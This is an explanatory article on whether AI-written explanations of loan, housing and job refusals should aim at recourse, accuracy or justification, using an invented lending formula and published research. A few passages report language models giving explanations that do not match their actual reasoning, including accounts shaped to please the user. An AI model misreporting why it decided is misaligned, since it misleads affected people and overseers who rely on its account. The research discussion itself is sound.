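# Should AI explanations to affected people aim at recourse, accuracy or justification?

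## Three ways to explain one refusal

Banks, landlords, employers and public agencies use automated systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a home, a job or a benefit. A person who is refused usually wants an explanation, and language models increasingly write it. That person is the *affected person*, as distinct from the operator who runs the system and the developer who built it. An explanation for an affected person can aim at *recourse*, by showing what would change the outcome, at *accuracy*, by reporting how the system reached the decision, or at *justification*, by giving reasons why the decision is right. Even a very simple decision can call for three different explanations, one for each aim.

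### An invented loan

The lender, the applicant and the scoring rule in this example are invented. The lender computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + number of credit cards,

with income and debt in tens of thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores 10 or more. The applicant earns $50,000, owes $10,000 and has one credit card. That makes 10 − 3 + 1 = 8, so the lender refuses. Depending on its goal, the lender could write any of these:

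| Goal | What the lender writes |
|---|---|
| Recourse | "If you repaid $7,000 of your debt and nothing else changed, we would approve this loan." |
| Accuracy | "Your income added 10 points, your debt took off 3 and your credit card added 1, which makes 8, and we approve from 10." |
| Justification | "People with your income and debt often fail to repay a loan like this, and we should not lend where default is likely." |

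If the lender's repayment records support the claim about default, all three sentences are true, and a reader learns something different from each. Someone who reads only the justification doesn't learn that credit cards count, or whether repaying $7,000 would be enough. Someone who reads only the recourse sentence knows what to do next, but not how much income mattered or whether the rule is sensible. The accurate sentence accounts for every point in the score, but the reader still has to work out what it would take to gain two more points, and gets no argument for penalising debt.

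The three sentences can also fail independently. If the lender raises the cut-off to 12 next month, the accurate sentence still correctly describes the old decision, but an applicant who repaid $7,000 on the lender's advice now scores 10.1 and gets a second refusal. If the repayment records show no link between debt and default, the justification fails, but the arithmetic in the other two sentences is still correct.

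Other advice would be as true as the advice about debt. An income of $60,000 would bring the score to exactly 10, and so would two more credit cards. The cards are probably the quickest route, but they would not improve the applicant's ability to repay. Getting them would be *gaming*, which means changing the facts a system measures without changing the quality those facts should indicate. A higher income would more plausibly be *improvement*, a change in the quality itself.

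### What caused the decision and what makes it right

The *decision function* is the rule, model or procedure that turns a person's facts into an outcome. For the invented lender, it is the formula together with the cut-off. *Recourse* is a person's ability to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one by changing facts within their control. The applicant has or lacks this ability regardless of what the lender writes. The usual way to inform people about recourse is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of how the facts would have to differ for the outcome to differ. But many counterfactual explanations offer no recourse. For example, a job applicant may learn that they would have got an interview if they were three years younger, but they cannot change their age.

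An *accurate explanation* reports what produced the decision. Technical papers call this property *faithfulness* and most often contrast it with *plausibility*. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing systems, defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce convincing text, but there is no guarantee that the text matches what the deciding model did.

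A *justification* gives reasons why a decision is right by the standards that should govern it, whether or not those reasons produced it. Philosophers of action draw a similar distinction between normative and motivating reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor, the British finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, and this is a normative reason because it counts in favour of the tax. A corrupt Chancellor might instead introduce the tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her motivating reason, but it does not count in favour of the tax. If she defended the tax in public by pointing to child obesity, her claims about obesity could be true, but she would be misreporting why she acted. This is *rationalisation*, which means presenting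 a plausible justification as the cause of a decision when it was not. The invented lender would be rationalising if a manager had frozen all lending that week to save cash and the applicant received the sentence about default anyway.

The encyclopedia uses Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful, to illustrate a further kind of reason. His belief explains the killing, although there was no infidelity and so nothing that could even seem to favour it. A scoring formula has no beliefs, but bad data can put a lender in a comparable position. Suppose the $10,000 debt belongs to a stranger with the same name, and the applicant's correct score was 11. The entry in the file explains the refusal, but no actual debt supports it.

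An applicant in that position has no use for advice on repaying debt. They want *contestation*, which means demanding that the lender review or revoke a past decision because it was wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish it from recourse in two ways. Recourse accepts the last decision as unproblematic and aims at the next one, so the two sides can cooperate, whereas contestation is adversarial and starts from the suspicion that the past decision was mistaken. The useful facts also differ. Race, gender and age are strong grounds for complaint if a decision depended on them, but a person cannot readily change them, so Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual explanation will serve both purposes. If the applicant with the stranger's debt were told that two more credit cards would be enough, they might get them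 and never find the mistake, whereas "your debt took off 3" would expose it at once. An institution engages in *explanation hacking* when it picks, from several true explanations, the one that serves its own interests.

Scholars disagree about what a justification has to achieve. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, also use the example of a refused loan. They explain the refusal by saying that the applicant's income is below the level needed to cover the instalments safely. They justify it by citing a credit policy that protects applicants from risks they cannot bear, and the statistics and regulatory guidelines behind the income threshold. On their account, a justification succeeds when the recipient can endorse the reasons even though the outcome is bad for them. This is a demanding test of how well the decision was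 communicated but a weaker test of whether it was right, because people can accept a reason that had nothing to do with the decision. Tajouri and colleagues recognise this danger. They describe a company that rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood and says it is supporting the local economy, when the address works as a proxy for wealth or ethnicity.

For Huang and Grote, justification concerns whether an institution should use the model at all on the whole population it affects. That depends on whether the model is reliable and fair, and whether the institution has the standing to use it. The invented lender has to justify both its use of the model and its decision about each applicant. It could have good grounds for scoring people by income and debt and still be wrong to refuse this applicant, as it was when the debt was someone else's.

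### From counterfactual explanations to recourse

Much of the vocabulary of recourse goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote in November 2017 in response to a dispute over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Explaining these decisions was difficult partly because a modern model may contain millions of interacting variables, and a layperson can do little with a description of them. Companies also had reasons to keep their models secret. Wachter and colleagues argued that an explanation need not describe the inside of the model. For example, it can tell a person who earned £30,000 and was refused a loan that they would have got it with an income of £45,000.

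Counterfactual explanations have this general form: the system returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and if those values had been different, with everything else constant, it would have returned score *p′*. Ideally the change is as small as possible, which Wachter and colleagues describe as the closest possible world in which the outcome differs. They adapted the idea from the theory of knowledge, where a fact explains a person's belief if the person would stop holding the belief were the fact not true, even when the fact is not a good reason for it. They mention someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust but doesn't justify it. In the same way, a counterfactual explanation of a loan refusal doesn't justify the refusal.

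They proposed that explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change for next time, but did not include justification among these aims. The understanding they had in mind was also narrow, since a counterfactual explanation describes how the outcome depends on outside facts without describing the model's internal logic. Under the invented formula, three credit cards would have brought approval, but the same would be true under many other formulas with quite different weights on income and debt.

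Researchers soon distinguished advice on how to change a decision from an explanation of it. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) wrote that recourse had not been formally studied in machine learning, and defined it as a person's ability to get the outcome they want while the model stays the same. They ruled out changes to facts such as age, and their method can prove that a given person has no recourse. For people who do have recourse, it lists changes that would flip the decision, such as going from five credit cards to three in their made-up example. They stated that these changes do not reflect the principal reasons for the prediction, but a person reading a notice based on such a list would not necessarily know that.

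Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, then objected that a counterfactual explanation gives people a target profile but not the steps to reach it. Facts about a person depend on one another. Someone who earns more will usually save more as well, so the smallest change in the data may not take the least effort. The same year, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, tabulated more than 50 technical papers, only four of them older than the 2017 proposal. The vast majority computed what profile would have got the loan, but not what a person should do to acquire it. More recently, Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, argues that the difficulty of a change varies from person to person and that a realistic method has to count the time it takes.

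### What "accurate" refers to when a language model writes the explanation

Almost all of this research assumed that a statistical model decides and a separate procedure explains. Language models now explain decisions in three different arrangements, and a sentence like "your debt counted against you" has to match something different in each.

In the simplest arrangement, fixed rules determine the decision and the language model puts it into words. An accurate explanation then reports which rules applied to which facts, and anyone with the rules can check it exactly. The invented loan is one example, and *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes another, a public housing application. A family had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a home suitable to live in, and under the US rules either fact bars admission. The language model Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that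 the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family brought its assets under the limit, it would be refused again because of the home. The explanation therefore lacked what Arunkumar calls *recourse validity*, which means that some change to the facts an explanation cites, with the request itself unchanged, would reverse the decision. Under the invented lender's formula, extra income can make up for debt, but when each rule is a bar on its own, a single correct reason can be useless as advice.

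In other cases, the language model explains the decision of another statistical model, such as a credit model that combines hundreds of decision trees. Nobody can read the points for income and debt directly off such a model, as they can with the invented formula, so developers estimate them with attribution methods. The best known, SHAP and LIME, assign each input a number for how far it pushed the result up or down. The language model then turns these numbers into prose. The explanation is accurate only if the prose matches the numbers and the numbers match the credit model.

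Either part can fail. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and gave a language model the four strongest factors in each case. In one case they audited, it described three of the four as raising the risk when the attributions showed them lowering it. That is a single case with a small model (2.7 billion parameters), but the problem is wider. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compared several language models and found that the more expensive ones were more faithful, while the two small ones got the direction of a factor right only 71 to 76% of the time. Many of the mistakes on German credit data concerned facts that sound bad, such as having no checking account. The language models wrote, as a reader would expect, that these facts counted against the applicant, when the credit model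 had counted them in the applicant's favour.

Better prose would not make the underlying attributions more reliable. In Pratama and Tseng's system, SHAP and LIME largely agreed on which inputs mattered most, but not reliably on their order. Pratama and Tseng therefore treat an attribution as "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it". *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) distinguishes between a language model that translates attributions it is given and one that has to infer the important factors itself. If developers leave out the attributions, the language model's text is an educated guess about a different model, however well it reads.

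An explanation is hardest to check when the language model giving it also made the decision, as when an agent screens job applications or turns down a user's request. To be accurate, the explanation has to reflect whatever in the model's computation produced the refusal, and there is no rulebook or separate score to check it against. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a model may give a coherent but misleading account because it tries to please the user, invents things or is biased.

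Such accounts still carry some information. One measure of this is *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an explanation helps an observer predict what the system would do on altered inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from every model tested improved other models' predictions of its behaviour, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The paper also reports a driving dilemma in which a model explained its choice, then made a choice that contradicted the explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. If a language model had refused the $50,000 applicant on its own judgement and cited the debt as the reason, one could test that explanation by removing the debt from the file and checking whether the model still refused.

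## Choosing which goal comes first

In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) imagine a bank's model that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. Two counterfactual explanations of the refusal are true. The applicant would have got the loan if they were five to ten years younger, or if they had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 a year more. Age weighed most in the decision, so the explanation about debt and income leaves out the main reason, but it is the only one of the two that the applicant can act on. A notice could include both, but the bank would still have to decide which one it owes the applicant. Philosophers have defended each of the three goals as the one that should come first, and they disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whether the decision was right and who can change it.

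### Recourse and the ability to plan

The fullest argument for recourse comes from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*. They start from the fact that people pursue most of what they want through long chains of means. For example, someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to look after a family. In outline, the argument goes:

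1. A good life requires the ability to make plans and carry them out over months and years.
2. Algorithms and bureaucracies control many of the steps in these plans, and they sometimes refuse people.
3. A person can plan around a refusal only if they know what would reverse it, and can plan with confidence only if they expect to be able to reverse later refusals too.
4. So institutions that make such decisions should give people recourse.

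Because of the third premise, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano treat recourse as a lasting ability rather than a single piece of advice. They borrow philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a robust good, which provides a benefit across many possible situations, not just the actual one. A friend, for instance, helps when it is easy and would still help if it became hard. They also offer a Kantian alternative, that human dignity lies partly in choosing goals and directing one's own life, which is hard to do without knowing what institutions require. To show how far the effects of one decision can reach, they cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those said they could not find another.

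This argument supports correcting errors as well as giving advice, because a person whose file wrongly shows a default cannot plan either. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano count both as recourse: changing one's own facts and getting an institution to correct its records, which they call appeal. If recourse means only changing facts within one's control, the premises support contestation as strongly as they support recourse.

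Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, reaches a similar position by asking what would justify a right to explanation. Vredenburgh bases the right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules they live under, act on those rules to get what they want, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested without being told the charge, can do none of these. The interest is weighty where an institution is hierarchical and people cannot realistically opt out of it. Only acting on the rules calls for anything like recourse, and for that Vredenburgh would give people the relevant rule and reliable general knowledge about how people come to satisfy it, such as what helps borrowers repay. Influencing the rules and holding decision-makers to account both require knowing the reasons behind the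 rules, which is closer to justification.

A third argument concerns what good recourse would look like. *From Explanation to Recommendation* (Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, 2022) uses the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they have a real opportunity to do or be, such as being healthy or educated, and not by what they are formally free to do. Two people with the same resources can have different capabilities if one is less able to turn them into a healthy life or a job. On this view, advice is valuable because it gives people options, and an option counts only if the person could really take it. An institution should therefore offer several routes that fit the person's circumstances. Advice to open a savings account could fail this test. Earlier researchers had treated that as something an applicant can do, but Venkatasubramanian and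 Alfano point out that an undocumented immigrant might not be able to.

However, the capability argument does not establish that recourse should come first. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien say they assume recourse is desirable and do not try to show that it is the best response to opaque systems. They also argue that recourse is a recommendation rather than a kind of explanation, and that calling it an explanation can hide bias because a search for useful advice leaves out facts such as race.

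Sullivan and Kasirzadeh develop this worry into an objection to putting recourse first. In their example, a fire spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer used flammable materials, against safety regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and had installed several fountains. The tenants could follow this advice in their next flat, but it is absurd because it asks them to change when the developer caused the problem. Similarly, a bank that tells the 65-year-old only about debt takes for granted that the refusal was proper and leaves the applicant to fix the problem. Even when a model is fair, telling a teacher that an engineer would have got the loan ignores how hard it is to change careers.

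Venkatasubramanian and Alfano anticipated part of this. They worry that people who receive very burdensome advice will blame themselves for not following it, like a would-be pilot who could pass the eyesight test only after risky surgery. Above some limit on that burden, they think the institution should say that recourse is probably not realistic. They also consider the objection that recourse distracts from the insecurity that makes a single refusal so damaging. They answer that recourse already exists but is badly distributed. Wealthy people pay lawyers to get parking tickets cancelled, and well-connected people call in favours to get jobs. Distributing recourse more fairly does not prevent anyone from reducing insecurity as well.

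That is a good answer to the charge of distraction, but it does little to help the 65-year-old. An appeal would correct a wrong record, but the bank has the applicant's age right, and the doubtful part is the rule. For bad rules, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano rely on panels of experts and affected groups, who would regularly check whether the facts a model uses are good stand-ins for the ones that should matter. An applicant told only about debt would have no reason to ask for such a check.

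Ji (2026) objects in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that recourse begins only once a system has fixed the target, such as admission or credit, so it cannot help a person work out whether that target is worth pursuing. This limitation matters more for an agent that advises people on careers than for one that explains loan refusals, since a loan applicant has usually settled on the goal already.

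### Accuracy and explanation hacking

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think explanations should aim first at understanding. Their argument can be put this way:

1. A refusal has many true counterfactual explanations, and for a complex model there may be thousands.
2. Some of them identify what the decision mainly depended on, while others identify minor influences.
3. People need the main influences to see who is responsible, to speak up for themselves and to plan.
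4. An institution that selects explanations by what the person can change may leave the main influences out.
5. So it should always explain what the decision mainly depended on. It may add advice, but should call it a recommendation.

They illustrate the second premise with apples falling from a tree. The moon's pull has a slight effect, but someone who mentions it and omits the weakening stem and the Earth's gravity has explained little. This standard requires more than truth, because both sentences about the 65-year-old are true.

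The strictness guards against explanation hacking. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh named it after p-hacking, in which researchers swap variables or stop collecting data at a convenient moment to get a publishable result. An institution can similarly generate thousands of counterfactuals and choose one that suits it. It could use this to hide a bias, or to give the applicant and the regulator incompatible explanations, without tampering with the model or the search method. Every sentence in the notice can be true, so checking it for false statements will not expose the problem.

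Recourse is especially open to hacking because it depends on so many judgements about what is feasible. An institution that leaves out every fact the applicant cannot change will leave out age, race and sex, the facts most likely to embarrass it, and it can say it did so to be helpful. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend that developers "pre-register" their method by recording in advance how they will choose among explanations, and keep to it even when the reader would prefer a different answer. They accept that this makes hacking harder but not impossible.

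The second premise is the weakest part of the argument because Sullivan and Kasirzadeh offer no method for separating main influences from minor ones. Even in the invented lender's formula, which has only three terms, it is unclear which influence is the main one. Income added the most points. Debt was the only fact that took points away, and without it the applicant would have scored 11 and got the loan. The lender could call either one the main reason, and with hundreds of inputs it would have far more room to choose. The lender could avoid this problem by reporting every point in the score, but only if the model is simple enough.

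Huang and Grote raise a different objection, that the main reason for a decision may not be the one a person needs. Suppose Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. Experience may have weighed more, but the dependence on race is enough for him to contest the decision. A search for advice will miss such grounds for complaint, since people can rarely change them, and a search for the main reason may miss them too. Looking for them directly takes a lot of computation. A Black woman might have been accepted as a white man but still refused as a white woman or a Black man, so checking one characteristic at a time is not enough, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. However, Huang and Grote don't require proof that the decision was wrong, only enough evidence of a serious possibility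 of error that the institution has to review it.

Some errors are in the data rather than the model, like the stranger's debt in the invented lender's file. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. The surest way to catch such a mistake is to show her the record, so an accurate explanation should include the facts the system used as well as how much they counted.

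A more basic objection to accuracy is that models often rely on *proxies*, facts that stand in for the ones that matter, and a layperson may learn little from hearing about them. Huang and Grote mention a well-known case where health costs proved a poor measure of health needs. An American healthcare system had used predicted spending to decide which patients should get extra resources. A patient who learned that their predicted spending was too low would know how the system had reached its decision, but not whether spending was a sensible basis for it. At the same level of spending, Black patients were sicker, so if care should go to those who need it most, the system was treating them wrongly. Knowing how the system worked does not settle whether need is the right standard, but nobody could have raised that question without knowing that spending stood in for need. The objection shows that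 an accurate explanation can be insufficient, but not that people can do without one.

### Justification in place of transparency

Some philosophers do draw the stronger conclusion. They argue that institutions should pursue justification *instead of* transparency about how an algorithm works:

1. People want transparency so that procedures will be fair, and so that they can plan, challenge decisions and know what to trust.
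2. All of these depend on whether decisions meet the standards that should govern them.
3. A description of the mechanism mostly identifies proxies, which do not show whether a decision meets those standards.
4. A sound justification does show this.
5. So justification serves these purposes at least as well as transparency, and makes transparency unnecessary.

In one arrangement, a model recommends a decision, a second model writes an argument for the recommendation, and a person reads the argument and decides whether to accept it. The argument need not match how the first model reached its recommendation. It becomes a rationalisation only if someone presents it as the cause of the recommendation.

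Their Chemo case shows the arrangement at its best. Dave has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but they would probably take away his appetite and cause mouth ulcers. He comes from a culture centred on food and sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy eating. His physician, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy because most patients would accept these side effects for a longer life. The AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which correlates with his preferences and with his susceptibility to side effects.

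Dave and Susan would learn from an accurate explanation that ethnicity had influenced the advice, but not why palliative care suits Dave. They might then reject good advice because it looked like discrimination. A justification would remind them how much food matters to him, which Susan had overlooked.

In this case the justification is clearly more useful. But unlike someone refused a loan, Dave makes the final decision and can check the stated reason against his own values, and the example assumes that the recommendation is right. Another patient from the same ethnic group might not care about food, and would have good reason to want to know that the system had relied on ethnicity. Huang and Grote describe a patient in roughly this position. A model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that it would not have done so if he ate meat. Vegan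 diets often contain little iron, so the pattern makes sense in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and patients with that condition tend to have too much iron. He can see that the pattern does not fit him only because he knows that the model used his diet.

The Bank Loan case, which the same philosophers raise against their own view, is the harder test. Sam is Black, has a credit score of 680 and applies for a loan. The bank refuses, giving as its justification that his score is below 720 and his income falls within a certain bracket. It typically refuses similar white applicants only below about 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, because the two reflect different attitudes to risk. A banker who reads one justification at a time will find each acceptable and may never notice the bias.

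They reply that someone should regularly audit the justifications for consistency. An auditor who compared Sam's notice with a white applicant's would see two different thresholds. They add that reading the mechanism would not settle whether the procedure is fair. Where racial injustice has affected people's wealth and savings, race can carry information about repayment that other data miss, so even a model that is equally accurate for every group may use race or a proxy for it. They accept that lending on this basis can still produce unfair results, but claim that the mere presence of race in a model does not prove that the procedure is unfair.

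An audit would work if the justifications always cited the threshold, but they don't have to. Suppose the bank refuses Sam, citing his credit score of 680, and approves a white applicant with the same score, citing ten years in the same job. Both reasons are sensible, and they don't contradict each other. A loan file contains so many facts that a capable language model will nearly always find a difference between two applicants that sounds relevant. The auditor could read every justification and find no inconsistency, even if race had decided both cases.

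To find out, the auditor would have to resubmit Sam's file with his race changed, along with his name, address and anything else that reveals it. Comparing approval rates for similar Black and white applicants would also help. Neither method requires access to the model's code, so the defenders of justification are right that auditors don't need to see its inner workings. These defenders would also have the bank disclose its training data and how it validated the model. But with both methods the auditor learns how outcomes depend on facts about people, which is the kind of information an accurate explanation contains and a set of justifications may lack. US discrimination law also starts from such evidence. As Vredenburgh describes it, an employer has to justify its hiring practice once there is a troubling statistical pattern, such as one group being hired at 80% or less of the rate of the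 most successful group.

Even if the audit works, it does not help Sam directly, because he has only his own notice and cannot compare it with anyone else's. The argument also depends on the banker. In a variation on the case, a banker requires a score of 700 from everyone, while the model secretly requires 710 from Indian applicants. By chance, no Indian applicant has scored between 700 and 710. The defenders of justification consider this procedure fair, because the banker's reasons and decisions are the same as they would be without the model. If an Indian applicant scored 705, the banker should notice that the model's recommendation broke the stated rule and overrule it. But if the model decided alone, no one would catch this and the applicant would be refused.

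Vredenburgh's account suggests a better form of justification, in which the decision-maker states the rule it applied and its main reasons for that rule. The statement can be simplified, but it has to describe the rule actually in use. Sam's bank would then have to defend requiring 720 from Black applicants and 660 from white ones, which it could hardly do. The reasons matter too, because an applicant rejected for a job over a poor credit score may not see anything wrong until the employer explains that it treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, which is a doubtful assumption.

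Much of the justification does not have to appear in individual notices. For Huang and Grote, experts have to show that the model is reliable, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so. But a person who contests a decision has to find the error themselves, which is harder, and an institution that offers only a general defence of its model gives them no information to help them find it.

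### Doubts about a right to an explanation

Each of these arguments assumes that institutions can explain their decisions without an unreasonable burden. Taylor (2024) doubts this in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*. People want explanations so that they can judge whether a decision was fair, keep some control over their lives, and assess whether a system harms society. For these purposes, an explanation has to identify the factors that made a difference to the decision and present them in a way that suits the person asking. Taylor argues that such explanations are difficult, and perhaps impossible, to get from many opaque systems. A right has to be worth the burden it imposes, so this difficulty counts against a right to explanation. Taylor would assess automated systems by their outcomes instead.

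Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations are sometimes valuable but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Huang and Grote place them among critics who fear a double standard, in which algorithms would have to be much more transparent than human institutions are.

Vredenburgh responds to the concern about cost by proposing that institutions owe people a high-level description of the rules, not a personalised account of every decision. Institutions would also provide free experts, such as caseworkers, to help people use the description. A general description can be enough for people to correct mistakes. For example, the Australian government's system for detecting welfare overpayments spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it issued mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal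 work. Once the method became public, people could correct these mistakes without knowing the details of their own case. US lenders already have to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, which also suggests that the burden is bearable.

Taylor's doubts are strongest when a language model both makes and explains a decision, and weakest when fixed rules decide. But people shouldn't necessarily have to accept decisions that nobody can explain. Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures where the stakes are high, the decision concerns harms or entitlements, and people have no chance to learn how to meet the rules. Assessing outcomes could reveal that Sam's bank treats Black applicants worse, but it would probably miss the wrong figure in Aisha's file. Huang and Grote object more broadly that assessing outcomes gives the affected person no role.

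### When each goal has the best claim

The disagreement is easier to manage if different goals can come first in different cases. The choice depends on whether the decision was correct, whether the person can change anything relevant, and whether they will apply again.

| Was the decision correct? | Can the person change a relevant fact? | Will they apply again? | First priority |
|---|---|---|---|
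| No, or nobody has checked | Yes or no | Yes or no | Accuracy |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Recourse |
| Yes | Yes | No | Justification |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Justification |

Correctness comes first because the other two questions matter much less if the decision was wrong. A person should not have to repay a debt they do not owe, or work around a rule the institution should not be using. Both the data and the rule have to be correct, since Aisha's bank had the wrong data and Sam's had the wrong rule. When an institution writes a refusal, it has often checked neither for that person. Accuracy is therefore the sensible default, and the explanation should include the data used and any fact that would be grounds for complaint, even if it was not the main reason.

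The case for putting recourse first is strongest when the decision was correct and the person has both a realistic way to change the outcome and another chance to apply. That chance must be with the same decision-maker or one that uses similar criteria. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe an academic who fails to get any job. The research universities advise the academic to publish more, while the small teaching colleges advise them to stop publishing and teach instead, so following either advice makes the other harder to follow. The criteria must also stay stable long enough for the person to act on the advice and reapply. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) found that standard methods can produce advice that stops working over time.

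If the decision was correct and the person cannot change it, or will not apply again, advice is of little use to them. The would-be pilot with poor eyesight can reasonably ask why the standard is so high, and deserves an answer about safety. The justification has to defend the rule the institution actually applied, because otherwise the pilot cannot tell a sound standard from a good excuse. There is also a strong case for putting justification first in cases like Dave's, where the person is free to reject the recommendation and needs reasons to decide.

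The 65-year-old's case falls in the first row. The bank relied mainly on age, and nobody has established that it was entitled to, so it should tell the applicant about age first. It can then add the advice about debt, labelled as advice, because the applicant may need the money before anyone settles whether the rule is acceptable.

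## Working out what would change the outcome

An institution that wants to offer recourse has to find changes that would turn its refusal into an approval, and then decide which to recommend. A computer can find the changes if the institution can run its decision function on altered facts. Choosing among them is harder, because it depends on how difficult each change would be for the applicant, and an application form rarely shows that.

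### The nearest profile that would succeed

Most methods start from the problem that Wachter and colleagues set in 2017. If x stands for the person's facts, x′ for an altered set of facts and h for the decision function, the problem is to

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to h(x′) = approve.

The solution is the profile most like the person's own that the institution would have approved. The invented lender's applicant was 2 points short of approval. A $10,000 raise would make up the difference, and so would repaying about $6,667 of debt. Getting two more credit cards would also work, but that would be gaming the score.

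Which change is nearest depends on how the lender measures distance. In the formula's own units, which are tens of thousands of dollars for income and debt, the nearest change is to debt, which has to change by only 0.67, compared with 1 for income and 2 for cards. If the lender measures income and debt in dollars instead, the change in cards becomes the nearest, because 2 is much less than 6,667, even though the applicant and the rule are the same.

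To avoid this problem, Wachter and colleagues divided each change by the fact's *median absolute deviation*. For income, the lender finds the median among its applicants, then the median of the applicants' distances from it. Suppose this gives $20,000 for income, $5,000 for debt and one card for the number of credit cards. A $10,000 raise is then only half the typical distance from the median, so it becomes the nearest change.

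| Unit of distance | $10,000 more income | $6,667 less debt | Two more cards | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of dollars; cards | 1 | 0.67 | 2 | Debt |
| Dollars; cards | 10,000 | 6,667 | 2 | Cards |
| Typical difference between applicants | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | Income |

The last measure gives the same answer whatever units the lender uses. But it reflects how much applicants differ from one another, which is a poor guide to how hard it is for any one of them to change. Incomes vary widely, so a $10,000 raise counts as small even for someone whose employer has frozen pay.

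In their survey, Karimi and colleagues describe several other measures, including the number of facts that change, the size of the largest change, and a mixture whose weights the practitioner chooses. They consider these measures sensible but ad hoc, and note that the law gives no formal guidance on which to choose. This leaves room for explanation hacking before the notice is written. For example, a lender that sells credit cards could pick the measure in the second row.

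Some measures also produce advice that nobody could follow. If the lender uses straight-line distance in the formula's units, the nearest approved profile has $2,857 more income, $4,286 less debt and one seventh of an extra credit card.

### Changes within the person's control

Ustun and colleagues dealt with such advice by searching for an *action*, a, which lists the change to each fact. They allowed only actions in A(x), the set open to a person with those facts:

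minimise cost(a; x), subject to h(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x).

In A(x), age can't change, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and the number of credit cards must be whole. The institution can add conditions, for example that the person changes at most one fact in a certain group. It can also choose the cost function. The ones Ustun and colleagues supply compare a person's percentile in the population before and after the change.

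Their method works for decision functions that add up weighted facts, as the invented lender's does. It divides the possible changes to each fact into a grid. A solver then either finds the easiest combination of changes that would reverse the decision or proves that none would. In their experiments this took less than a tenth of a second.

The proof matters because some people have no recourse. A search for the nearest profile might return one in which the person is younger, or it might return nothing because it missed a profile that exists. Either way, the institution would not know whether the person had a realistic option.

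Suppose the invented lender also takes off 6 points for a past bankruptcy that will stay on file for years, leaving the applicant with 2. Repaying the whole debt would add 3 points and a $10,000 raise would add 2. If the lender counts at most three cards, two more cards would add another 2. The total would then be 9, so the applicant has no recourse. This assumes the applicant cannot get a raise of more than $10,000. A $20,000 raise would bring the total to 11.

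Ustun and colleagues recommend setting such limits loosely, so that an institution doesn't wrongly tell people they have no options. But with loose limits, a model can seem to offer everyone recourse even if some people would have to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million. An institution checking its model should therefore assess how difficult recourse would be, as well as whether it exists.

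They also show that a model that adds up weighted facts gives everyone recourse if it uses only facts that people can change and doesn't give everyone the same answer. If it also uses a fact that people can't change, and the other facts can change only within limits, some people may be unable to qualify. A stricter cut-off can have the same effect. Lack of recourse doesn't prove that the model is bad. In one of their examples, the most accurate possible rule approves only people who have every trait on a list, so it always rejects anyone who lacks a trait they cannot acquire.

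### From changed facts to actions

The calculation so far assumes that a person can change one fact while the others stay the same. Karimi and colleagues replaced x + a with the profile the person would actually have after acting:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to h(x after a) = approve and a ∈ A(x).

Working out "x after a" requires a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that describe how each fact depends on other facts and on unrecorded background factors. The computer infers these factors from the person's current facts, sets the facts the person acts on to new values, recalculates everything that depends on those facts, and applies the decision function to the result.

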